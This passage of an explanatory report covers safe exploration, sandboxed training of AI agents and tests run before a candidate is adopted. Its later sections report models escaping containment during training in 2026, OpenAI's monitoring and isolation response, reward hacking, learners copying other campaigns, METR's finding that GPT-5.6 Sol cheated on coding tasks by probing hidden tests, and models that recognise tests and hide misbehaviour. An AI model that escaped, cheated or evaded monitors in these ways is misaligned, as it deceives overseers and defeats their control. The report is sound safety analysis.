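However, every camera run began with 200,000 steps of data collection during which safety did not count. These steps made up less than 5 per cent of the data. As and colleagues explain that a network with random initial weights cannot be safe without some prior knowledge, and they describe the warm-up as a substitute for practice under control or supervision. The safe starting point therefore came from unsafe practice, which an operator would have to arrange somewhere harmless.

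### Faster calculations

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take about eight times as long. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements near each state. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, divides the world into cells and keeps running totals for each one. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has.

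The drawback is that the ranges stay fairly wide. The distance from the estimate to either bound has two parts:

β = Lλ + noise term

λ is the radius within which the algorithm averages measurements. The noise term shrinks as measurements accumulate, but Lλ does not, because scores within the radius may really differ by that much. In the experiments L was 0.08 and λ was 1, so neither bound could come closer than 0.08 to the estimate. On the 20-by-20 grid that Murali and colleagues used first, their formula gives a noise term of about 0.04 after 25 nearby measurements and 0.02 after 100. Four times the work narrows the range from 0.12 on either side to 0.10.

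Wide ranges make the safe set grow slowly, and Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more iterations than its rival. If opposite corners of the grid are 38 moves apart and each of the 400 cells needs 25 measurements, their worst-case bound on the exploration phase is 38 × 400 × 25 = 380,000 moves. In practice the phase ends sooner, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring cells. But on a live system the number of trials is often the main constraint, and faster calculation doesn't reduce how many the method needs.

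The second experiment used real terrain data from Mars. It treated slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of a 40-by-40 grid. It compared CoLSafe-MDP with a version of Wachi and Sui's Gaussian-process method, SNO-MDP, that stops expanding the safe set early. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without breaking the safety limit, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and broke it once.

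Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states against 674, but a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,330 are safe. Either the grid was larger than they state or the count means something else. Even a correct count would favour the method that did not stop early. The speed gain is more believable because it follows from how the algorithm works. A difference of one violation is too small to show which method is safer.

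### Actions that do not go as planned

CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP both assume that an action leads exactly where the agent intends. A real rover may aim for a safe patch of ground and skid onto the dangerous patch beside it.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making both extra conditions stricter. An agent may attempt a move only if every state it could end up in is safe and has a way back. To find the states with a way back, the algorithm keeps only those where some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the old safe set and no chance of taking it anywhere unsafe. Each discarded state may have been on another state's only route back, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes.

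Shinde and colleagues tested the method in simulation against an earlier safe-exploration algorithm that ignores randomness. To make the comparison fairer, they let the earlier algorithm check the next intended state and replan if it looked unsafe. In the first test, a robot crossed a grid to reach a goal, but each move went as intended only 35 per cent of the time. Otherwise the robot slid diagonally to one side or the other. In the second, the robot could end up anywhere, with random errors in each move. In the third, a robot arm had to push its way past objects of unknown weight without tipping any too far.

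| Test | Method | Reached the goal safely | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Earlier algorithm | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Open ground, 425 trials | Earlier algorithm | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Objects, 55 trials | Earlier algorithm | 36.4% | 50.9% |
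| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, lower assumed randomness | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, higher assumed randomness | 76.4% | 0% |

The new algorithm did much better than the earlier one in every test. In the grid test, where its result was perfect, it knew the exact probability of each slip. On open ground it assumed a variance of 0.1025, close to the true value of 0.1, and still broke the limit in 29 of 425 trials. Shinde and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor settings in the Gaussian process that estimated safety. The versions for open ground and for objects also drop the guarantee of a way back, so the robot can get stuck.

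The relaxed version normally adds a safety margin of several standard deviations to its estimates. Each time it finds no new target to explore, it cuts that margin by 1 per cent, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a state that just passes at the minimum has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe. More robots reached the goal with this version, but more also broke the limit. An operator might accept this trade-off for a warehouse robot, but should decide before the robot gets stuck.

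Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, which pushed between weighted Pringles cans in two arrangements without tipping any past the limit. A comparison controller that headed straight for the goal knocked the cans over. The test showed that the method runs on real hardware, but two arrangements are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### What the guarantee depends on

Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning of this kind is impossible without assumptions, because in a system that can change abruptly, a slight change in policy may produce completely different behaviour. Wachi and Sui note that an agent without a safe seed has no permissible first move.

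The most delicate assumption is the value of L. Suppose the company believes that the server's score falls by at most 0.02 per extra customer, but the true figure is 0.05. The agent still certifies a load of 115, where the score could now be as low as

0.8 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.05

The company wanted half the memory free but may have only a twentieth free. With the correct L, the agent would have stopped at 106. A cautious engineer would choose a large L, because guessing too high slows the agent without making it unsafe. If L is large enough, though, the agent never leaves the seed.

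Murali and colleagues suggest that engineers can estimate L from data more intuitively than the equivalent setting for a Gaussian process. But the data come from the safe region, where safety may change much more slowly than it does beyond. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time a customer spends in the system is proportional to 1/(capacity − load). If the capacity is 120, that time grows by half between loads of 90 and 100 and quadruples between 100 and 115. An engineer who measured only up to 100 would badly underestimate how steeply it rises after that. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most current methods for making the user choose a critical extra setting of this kind, and proposes working directly from the Gaussian process instead. This removes one setting, but the Gaussian process must still correctly describe how quickly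 safety can change.

The measurements also have to be right on average. If the monitoring software always reports 0.1 more free memory than there is, collecting more data narrows the range around the wrong value, so the agent becomes more confident without becoming safer.

### Agents that work in language

The papers above report tests on robots, simulated machines and the tuning of settings, but none on agents built on language models. How far the method extends to those agents can therefore only be inferred from its assumptions. It looks unlikely to work for most of what such an agent does, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between its tasks.

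Everyone would agree that loads of 100 and 115 are 15 customers apart, but the distance between two commands is harder to define. The commands to restart server 12 and server 21 are almost identical, but server 21 may be the only one that takes payments. An instruction to delete a folder of old logs may differ by one character from an instruction to delete the folder that contains it. Engineers can convert text into lists of numbers and calculate the distance between them, but safety would have to change slowly with that distance. If moving a single unit can take the score from 0.8 to zero, L is at least 0.8, and the agent can certify only tasks within 0.375 of a unit, so it might never certify anything new.

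Some of the other conditions are easier to meet than others. A long log of successful restarts makes a reasonable seed. Measuring safety after each step is harder when failures are delayed, because the agent may take many more steps before one appears. The agent often has no way back, because it cannot undo actions such as sending an email to a customer.

The method may still work for narrow parts of the job. The company could let a safe-set algorithm choose the number of customers per server, within a range that engineers trust, and let the agent write the rest of the configuration file. Testing the agent's changes in small steps on the live system would offer no comparable guarantee, because nobody can say which changes are small.

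This is a good reason to let the agent learn in a sandbox, where it can cross the threshold without harming anyone, so the company doesn't need to know L beforehand. The failures also show the engineers which settings are dangerous.

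## Learning a new task in a restricted sandbox

The online shop's operations agent will practise configuration changes in a *sandbox*, a restricted technical environment where a system can act without affecting the outside world. It has little in common with a *regulatory sandbox*, a legal arrangement that relaxes rules for a supervised live pilot but does not technically isolate the system.

### What the sandbox contains

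The company first needs something for the agent to practise on. It could copy the software of ten of its 400 servers onto separate machines and replay recorded customer traffic to them. It could also write a simulator, a program that calculates how the servers would respond. The copy behaves more like the real servers, but the simulator can run through a busy Friday evening in a minute.

The agent acts through its tools, so the engineers replace each tool with a stand-in that accepts the same requests. If the agent asks to email a customer about an outage, the stand-in records the message without sending it and returns the reply the real mail server would have given. The stand-in also has to return failures, such as a refused connection, so that the agent can learn how to handle them.

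Some developers use a language model to produce the tools' replies. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* mentions this technique among recent advances in testing. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes an OpenAI method that replays earlier conversations through a new model before its release. For coding agents, the method simulates the tool calls instead of running them on live systems. A real tool might never give the invented replies, in which case the agent learns to handle situations that don't occur.

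The practice data can be copied from real orders or synthetic. Real orders contain oddities that nobody would think to invent, but they also contain names and payment details, which a model may memorise. Synthetic data avoids the privacy problem and can include events that have never happened at the shop, such as losing half its servers at once. The company will probably want both.

Passwords and keys for live systems stay outside the sandbox. The stand-ins for those systems accept dummy keys, and the engineers search the copied configuration files for real ones. Limits on processor time, memory and storage stop a faulty experiment from exhausting the machines it runs on. The logs record every request, reply and change, and go to a store that the agent can add to but cannot read or alter.

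Each of these barriers can be weak or strong. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a scheme from March 2026 for rating them, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4:

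- 0: nothing enforces the rule.
- 1: the rule holds only if the program inside cooperates.
- 2: software enforces the rule against the program, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the core of the operating system enforces the rule, and nobody can lift it once it applies.
- 4: the forbidden resource does not exist inside the sandbox.

An instruction telling the agent not to use the internet would score 1, while a machine with no network device would score 4. The scheme counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, so a strong network barrier can't make up for exposed credentials. Its published scores for 26 products deserve some caution because TechRadar notes that nearly all of them come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The scheme also has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and its logging score doesn't account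 for how long a warning takes to reach a person.

### What may leave

Only logs and a frozen candidate should leave the sandbox. The candidate is a set of files, so engineers can copy it, compare it with the incumbent and calculate its *hash*, a short code that changes if anybody alters the files. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* likewise ties its "Trust Certificate", a machine-readable record of test results, to a specific version of an agent.

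The running agent stays inside the sandbox because it may hold open connections, unfinished tasks and recent memories that nobody has examined, and it would keep changing after the tests. The logs also need care, because the agent produced part of the text in them. If the company uses another AI system to read the logs, that system should treat any instructions in them as data.

### From first attempt to frozen candidate

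Voyager (2023) was an early agent that, according to Lonkar's summary, built up its own skills by interacting with an environment. Agents from 2026 follow a similar cycle but have stricter rules about what they may keep.

The engineers begin by choosing a task narrow enough to score. They might pick the limit on customers per server and define success as a simulated busy evening with no lost orders. They also reserve some problems for testing, so that the agent cannot learn from them during practice.

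The agent then attempts the task many times. Failures are useful only if someone can tell what caused them. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a way to find the cause, designed for agents that control a body such as a robot's. It uses two versions of the agent. The runtime agent sees only what it would see in service. The privileged agent starts from matching situations, with the same model and skills, but also receives information available only in practice. An analyser compares their attempts.

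In the server sandbox, the engineers might tell the privileged agent that they had deliberately slowed the disk on server 12. If that agent solved the problem and the runtime agent did not, the skill would probably be sound and the runtime agent would need a better way to diagnose the fault. If both failed, the skill would need revising.

Scoring is difficult because a learner improves whatever the score measures. If the score penalized error messages, the agent could do well by switching off error reporting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls this reward hacking, which means finding ways to earn high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. The company should therefore score the simulated customers' experience and ignore the agent's own account of the evening.

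One good score may also be luck. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a method for agents that use websites, keeps only the attempts that a separate verifier marks as successful and groups those that followed similar instructions. If a group is large enough, the method extracts one general skill from it and tests the skill on held-out tasks. New skills can call older ones, and the method compacts the skill library at set intervals. At the end of each round, it trains the agent's model to reproduce the behaviour.

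### Where the skill is stored

Lonkar describes an agent's configuration as six parts: its model, prompts, memory, tools, the logic that coordinates them, and its governance constraints. An agent can therefore learn a skill without any change to its model. The governance constraints, which include the agent's permissions, are the only part the learner must not be able to change.

The choice of storage affects how easily engineers can inspect the skill or remove it:

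| Where the skill is | Example | Can engineers read it? | How they remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A script that raises the customer limit in steps and checks free memory after each | Yes, and they can test it separately | Delete the script and repair anything that calls it |
| Prompt | An instruction to change payment servers last | Yes, but its effect is harder to predict | Restore the earlier text |
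| Memory | A note that a limit of 140 crashed a server | Yes, entry by entry | Delete the note and whatever the agent derived from it |
| Weights | A learned tendency to choose lower limits before a holiday | No | Restore the earlier model |

*VeriHarness* (2026) suggests that readable skills can improve performance a good deal. A model that checks and revises the work of other agents built a library of instructions from its failures on development tasks, while the model itself, its checking procedure and its general tools stayed the same. Starting from an empty library, it improved its score on held-out tasks by 11.0 points on the APEX-Agents benchmark and 5.7 points on SpreadsheetBench 2. The learned library also did better than one written by people. One learned instruction is to list every item the task requests and compare how the candidate answers deal with each.

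*Skill-V* (2026) points out that as a library grows, its skills come to conflict about where each applies, because most existing systems add a skill after each failure but seldom question the old ones. It proposes treating each skill as a versioned contract that evidence can refute, and accepting a revision only if it keeps the skill's meaning and does no worse on the earlier evidence. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* similarly requires a revision that fixes one task to run through the whole suite of 22, because several tasks share a skill.

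These precautions seem worthwhile. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, found that skill libraries with a real check on entry usually outperform those that accept whatever the agent proposes. It adds that this supports some verification over none, but does not show that more is always better. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the same field, concludes that the main obstacle has shifted from generating skills to verifying them on entry.

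Finally, the engineers freeze the candidate skill and test it. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a strict procedure in which a coordinating program checks the records and the code, and any change cancels the attempt. The program draws 100 new test situations at random only after freezing the skill, so nobody could have prepared the skill for them. A skill that fails in more than five situations does not pass and gets no second try. How much this test proves is a statistical question that belongs to verification.

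*Compile Once, Run Cheap* also reports that some learners copied from one another when an earlier version of the procedure ran without isolation. In 5 of 58 learning campaigns, the agent writing the skill had read and copied code, notes or scores from other campaigns on the same machine. This harmed no outsiders, but the results no longer showed what each campaign had learned for itself. If the online shop trains several copies of its agent at once, it should give each one its own sandbox.

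### A plasma controller trained in a simulator

The best-documented physical case comes from nuclear fusion. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped device that holds a very hot, electrically charged gas, called a plasma, inside a magnetic field. A controller has to keep adjusting the voltages on the magnetic coils to stop the plasma from drifting or changing shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network for this task entirely in a simulator, then ran it on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a research machine in Switzerland with a vessel 1.5 metres high and 19 control coils.

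Engineers normally calculate the coil currents for each plasma shape beforehand and then design several separate controllers to correct the errors. A new shape requires a lot of new design work. There is also little or no data to train a controller on, so Degrave and colleagues needed a simulator to train one for shapes that TCV had never produced.

The simulator calculated how the coil voltages would change the plasma's shape and current. To save computing time, it left out how heat and current spread through the plasma and described their distribution with simple curves. Even so, training used 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and generally took one to three days. At each step, the network received a score for how closely the plasma matched the targets for position, current and shape.

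Degrave and colleagues helped the skill carry over to the real machine by imitating the hardware's imperfections in practice runs, including delays, noisy sensors and small errors in the power supplies. At the start of each run, the program also picked new values for plasma properties such as electrical resistance and pressure, within ranges taken from earlier TCV experiments. It hid these values from the network, which therefore had to learn one way of controlling the plasma that worked for all of them.

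They called the third measure "learned-region avoidance". They knew that the simulator represented the plasma poorly in some conditions. A network that learned to score well there would be exploiting the simulator's errors, and its success would probably not carry over to TCV. They therefore penalized these conditions or stopped the simulation when the plasma reached them. A stop brought a large negative reward, so the network learned to avoid them. It learned to respect operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, in the same way.

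Degrave and colleagues also used learned-region avoidance for a hardware fault. When the current in a coil reversed direction and the controller commanded too little voltage, TCV's power supplies could get stuck and deliver no current for some time. After the team marked currents near zero as undesirable, the network learned to raise the voltage during a reversal. In both uses, people had to know about the problem first, so the method offers no protection against a simulator error that nobody has noticed.

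During training, the network added random variation to its actions to explore. Before using it on the real machine, Degrave and colleagues removed the variation, converted the network into a fixed program and tested that it always produced an output within 50 microseconds. They used a second, larger network only during training, to evaluate the actions. TCV's ordinary controller started each plasma and then handed over to the learned one, which ran without further tuning.

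In the first test, the controller had to change the plasma's current, shape and position over about a second and then return the plasma to a state suitable for shutdown. A reasonable aim was to stay within 5,000 amperes of the target current and 2 centimetres of the target shape. Its typical errors were 620 amperes and 0.75 centimetres. Controllers trained in the same way produced several other shapes that interest fusion researchers, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

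These results show that a skill learned in a simulator can work on a demanding machine on the first attempt, but they cover a small number of experiments on one tokamak. Degrave and colleagues describe only one repeated experiment, in which the controller performed similarly both times. They also say that the controller isn't guaranteed to avoid a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma. They recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic cut-off for tokamaks that can't tolerate disruptions.

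The later paper *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) warns that an improvement in simulation may not be as large on the machine, so it reports further tests on TCV. It also found that a controller trained for one task did worse on new tasks the more they differed from the original, though large changes in plasma current were easier than large changes in position.

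*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), a study of another tokamak, explains that the range of training conditions determines where a controller is robust. Outside that range, the controller may still work, but less precisely. The range is a designed envelope that has not yet been validated. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping at TCV with a related method and leaves its use in routine operation to future work.

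### Fidelity against isolation

The plasma simulator was safe almost by construction, because the network inside it could only set 19 voltages and the simulation needed no outside connection. Few agents that work with software are so easy to confine. An operations agent needs software packages, documentation and messages from other services, and an agent that will browse the web has to practise on something like the web. Each connection to an outside system makes the sandbox more realistic but also gives the agent a possible way out.

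The risk grows faster than an engineer might expect. If each connection has an independent probability p of containing a weakness that the agent could exploit, the probability that at least one of n connections does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each connection has a 2 per cent chance of containing a weakness the agent can exploit, the chance of at least one such weakness is about 10 per cent with five connections and about 64 per cent with fifty. These figures assume that weaknesses are independent, but real ones are not, since several services may use the same faulty software. More importantly, the chance for each connection depends on the learner. A model that is good at finding security flaws might get through a connection that would stop an agent trained only to change server settings.

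Some of the connections serve researchers rather than the learner. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who wrote that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them. He doubted that the security gain would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

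Logging what happens in a sandbox creates a connection to the outside. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI reduced the connections from its training systems during the summer but kept some to services for measurements, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost all of these services. A company that wants full logs and strong isolation therefore has to secure the logging service as carefully as the sandbox.

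Instead of connecting a sandbox to an outside system, developers can put a copy of that system inside it. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an "offline world", a saved version of the web in which models can learn to browse, search and use applications. This removes the need for a live connection but loses some realism. A saved page from a shop can show last month's prices, but the agent can't learn what happens after it places an order unless somebody also simulates how the shop handles orders. The operations agent would face the same limit with recorded traffic, because the recording doesn't change when a slow site would drive customers away.

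### What the laboratories changed in 2026

Business Standard reports that during 2026, models being trained or tested at several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accessed outside systems without permission. The laboratories' responses give some idea of what it takes to isolate a very capable learner.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It had already stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It now required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. It also redesigned its network controls so that no single compromised component could give access to the internet. OpenAI said these measures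 had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run that used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

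OpenAI paused its frontier training again after a further incident on 20 September. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October with stronger containment and no live internet access. OpenAI said its testing agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to use, or that only the monitors would catch, and the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

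According to InfoCom, Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its offline training on 23 October. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools and had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

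### Is practice in a sandbox cheap?

The changes at OpenAI show that isolation has drawbacks and can fail. The argument for learning first assumes that a system can try things in isolation with little downside, and the break-even calculation for the online shop set the cost of the sandbox at 200 without accounting for either problem.

Suppose that monitoring raises the cost to 240, and that an escape has one chance in a thousand of happening and would cost 100,000. The expected loss from an escape is then 100. An agent able to break out of a sandbox would be no safer on live servers, so the sensible comparison is with the engineers, whose failures cost 400 over the same 200 changes. If the sandbox removes a share c of the agent's failures, it is worth using only when

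240 + 100 + 1,000(1 − c) < 400

which means that c must exceed 94 per cent. Without monitoring or escapes, the figure was 80. At two chances in a thousand, no sandbox would be good enough.

These numbers are invented, and for most learners the chance of an escape is far smaller. The plasma controller had no means of attempting one. A small model that can only choose a customer limit between 50 and 500 is nearly as easy to contain, so letting it practice carries little risk. Practice is risky for a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills, even if the task it is learning is harmless, because the danger comes from its other abilities.

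As with a dual-use skill, someone has to give permission before such a model starts practicing. OpenAI now does something similar by including large-scale attacks on its own containment in the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead. A simpler option for the online shop is to teach the task to the least capable model that can learn it.

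## Checking what was learned before it leaves the sandbox

After weeks of practice, the operations agent may handle 95 per cent of its simulated Friday evenings without losing an order. That score is weak evidence for giving it real servers, partly because the engineers picked the candidate for its score. Suppose they trained 20 versions that would each solve 80 per cent of all the problems they could meet. On 100 practice problems, luck typically moves a score by about 4 points, so the best of the 20 will probably score around 87. The engineers would then overstate its ability by about 7 points, even if they ran every test correctly.

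The scoring program may also be wrong, or the agent may have learned to score well without doing the job. Even a correct score for configuration changes does not measure the agent's older skills. For example, the agent may now rewrite a server's settings when the server only needed a restart.

Fresh problems remove the selection effect for a single candidate. The 100-case test in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* allows five failures, so a skill with a true failure rate of 10 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of passing. But if the agent submits 20 such skills, the chance that at least one passes is about 69 per cent.

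### The adoption rule

Lonkar combines remedies for these problems in a rule called Evidence-Governed Evolution. The rule divides the test cases into three sets. The agent practises on the development set, and the engineers use the validation set to choose among versions. Nobody opens the audit set until the engineers have frozen the candidate and fixed the measures, the pass marks and the method of analysis. If they use an audit result to improve the candidate, the improved version counts as a new candidate and needs new cases.

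The candidate and a comparator work through the same audit cases and receive a score between 0 and 1 on each. The difference d between their scores therefore lies between −1 and 1. Pairing them in this way removes some of the luck, because a hard evening is hard for both. If Δ is the average difference over all cases of the declared kind, Lonkar's three conditions take this form:

- Δ ≥ δ on at least one main objective, where δ is the smallest improvement worth having.
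- Δ ≥ −ε on every protected skill, where ε is the largest loss the company will accept.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as a ban on reading payment keys.

On the main objective, the agent is compared with whoever or whatever does the job now. For a new skill, this may be a group of people, and the shop's engineers will not sit through 1,000 simulated evenings. The company could instead run the engineers' usual settings through the same evenings. This would make the agent look slightly better than it should, because real engineers would adjust the settings during the evening.

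On protected skills, Lonkar compares the candidate with a fixed earlier version. Otherwise, ten updates that each lost 0.02 against their predecessor could together lose 0.20, although every one of them had passed. If the company later replaces the fixed version, the new one has to pass its own test against the old one, with a permitted loss ρ. The total loss since the original version can then be at most

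ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

after k replacements. With ε at 0.02 and three replacements at 0.01 each, the limit is 0.05. This sum holds only if the measure and the kind of cases stay the same throughout.

Averages hide rare disasters. If the AI system destroys the order database on one evening out of 1,000, the mean barely changes. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for such events.

### What 1,000 cases can certify

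The company can't observe Δ directly. It has only the average difference in its sample, d̄, so Lonkar subtracts a margin for bad luck and applies the pass marks to the result. The margin comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true value. For n cases and an accepted error probability e, the lower bound is

L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n)

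With 1,000 cases and an error of 5 per cent, the margin is √(2 × 2.996 / 1,000), or about 0.077. If the agent beats the engineers' settings by 0.10 on average, the company can certify a gain of only 0.023. If the company had set δ at 0.05, the agent would not pass. The evidence would be inconclusive, and Lonkar wants the log to record this separately from a rejection, although the engineers' settings stay in service either way.

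Tests of protected skills are just as demanding. If the candidate scores 0.01 below the earlier version on restarts, the lower bound on the difference is −0.087, so the candidate fails if the allowed loss, ε, is 0.05. It would take about 3,700 cases to show that the loss was acceptable.

These figures assume that the scorer is right. Lonkar checks it by having a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people following a fixed protocol, score a separate sample of m cases. Let w be the amount by which the everyday scorer overstates the candidate's advantage on one case, w̄ its average in that sample, and c the accepted error for this step. The lower bound becomes

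L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [ w̄ + √(8 ln(1/c) / m) ]

The new margin is twice as wide as the old one for the same number of cases, because w can lie anywhere between −2 and 2.

Testing many candidates widens both margins. To keep the overall risk of a false pass below α, Lonkar gives candidate number j, with R tests per candidate, the error allowance

e = c = 3α / (π² j² R)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the allowances total at most α, however many candidates the agent proposes. The count must not restart after a rejection. The table shows the margins at an overall error of 5 per cent, for samples of 1,000 cases in which the scorer shows no average bias.

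| Situation | Margin for luck | Margin for the scorer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, one test, trusted scorer | 0.077 | None | 0.077 |
| One candidate, one test, calibrated scorer | 0.086 | 0.172 | 0.258 |
| First candidate, three tests | 0.103 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Tenth candidate, three tests | 0.141 | 0.281 | 0.422 |
| Hundredth candidate, three tests | 0.170 | 0.341 | 0.511 |

If the company no longer assumes its scorer is accurate, an observed gain of 0.10 is not enough to certify any improvement. Lonkar also calculates how many cases a good candidate needs for a very high chance of passing. When the true advantage exceeds the pass mark by 0.10, the first candidate needs 16,913 audit cases and 67,651 calibration cases for each test, and the hundredth needs 46,386 audit cases and 185,543 calibration cases.

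Few companies could pay people to score 67,651 cases. The online shop can avoid most of this cost by counting lost orders in the simulation. That count is both the everyday score and the trusted one, so there is no discrepancy to estimate. There is no such count for an agent that writes letters to customers, so its owner will probably have to accept a weaker guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the worst possible spread of results. If the candidate did better on 10 per cent of the evenings and tied on the rest, a standard large-sample calculation would give a margin of about 0.016 instead of 0.077. Lonkar mentions sharper bounds that use the observed spread, each with its own assumptions.

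The opposite mistake is to count related cases as independent. If the 1,000 problems come from 20 simulated evenings with 50 problems each, and each evening's problems succeed or fail together, the company effectively has only 20 independent cases. The margin is then about 0.55, so no plausible gain would pass.

### A scorer that flatters

Lonkar tested the calibration step in a statistical simulation, with no real agent. Each simulated campaign produced ten candidates. About half were truly better than the incumbent by 0.25, and the others were worse by 0.10. The pass mark was 0.05. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of sample size and scorer bias, and compared the full rule with a version that trusted the scorer.

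When the scorer overstated every candidate's advantage by 0.25, the trusting version accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates by chance, so this version probably failed almost every time it could. The bias made a harmful candidate appear 0.15 better than the incumbent, and larger samples only made that false result more precise. With a bias of 0.10, the same candidate appeared no better than the incumbent, and the trusting version accepted no harmful candidates.

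The calibrated rule accepted no harmful candidate under any of these conditions. It accepted all the good candidates with 20,000 or more cases per sample, but only 53 to 76 per cent of them with 5,000, depending on the scorer's bias. That spread is odd, because calibration should cancel the bias and leave the share roughly constant.

Lonkar then broke one of the rule's assumptions. The scorer was biased by 0.25 on the audit cases but only by 0.05 on the calibration cases, as might happen if the company calibrated it on quiet evenings and used it on busy ones. The calibrated rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. For the online shop, calibrating on evenings as busy as those when it will use the scorer therefore matters more than adding another 10,000 cases.

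### Counting shortcuts

A score also depends on how the testers treat a candidate that breaks the rules of a test. METR (2026), which tests frontier models, faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

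METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same software.

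| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

According to Transformer, the standard method would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving the attempts out was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

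The best way to count shortcuts depends on the decision. A company considering more authority for an agent should count them as failures, because the agent did not show that it could do the job within the rules. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model might be has reason to also look at the higher scores that come from counting shortcuts as successes, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. In either case, the evaluator should choose how to count shortcuts before seeing the results.

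A promotion gate also needs a separate record of attempts to cheat. If the operations agent solved 97 per cent of its audit cases honestly and tried to read the scoring program in the other 3 per cent, its score would look excellent, but it should fail a mandatory check because of those attempts. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the company should test the agent with the instructions it will have in service.

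METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehavior. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### When the candidate recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. New test cases don't help if they look as artificial as the old ones, and a larger sample only measures the test behaviour more precisely.

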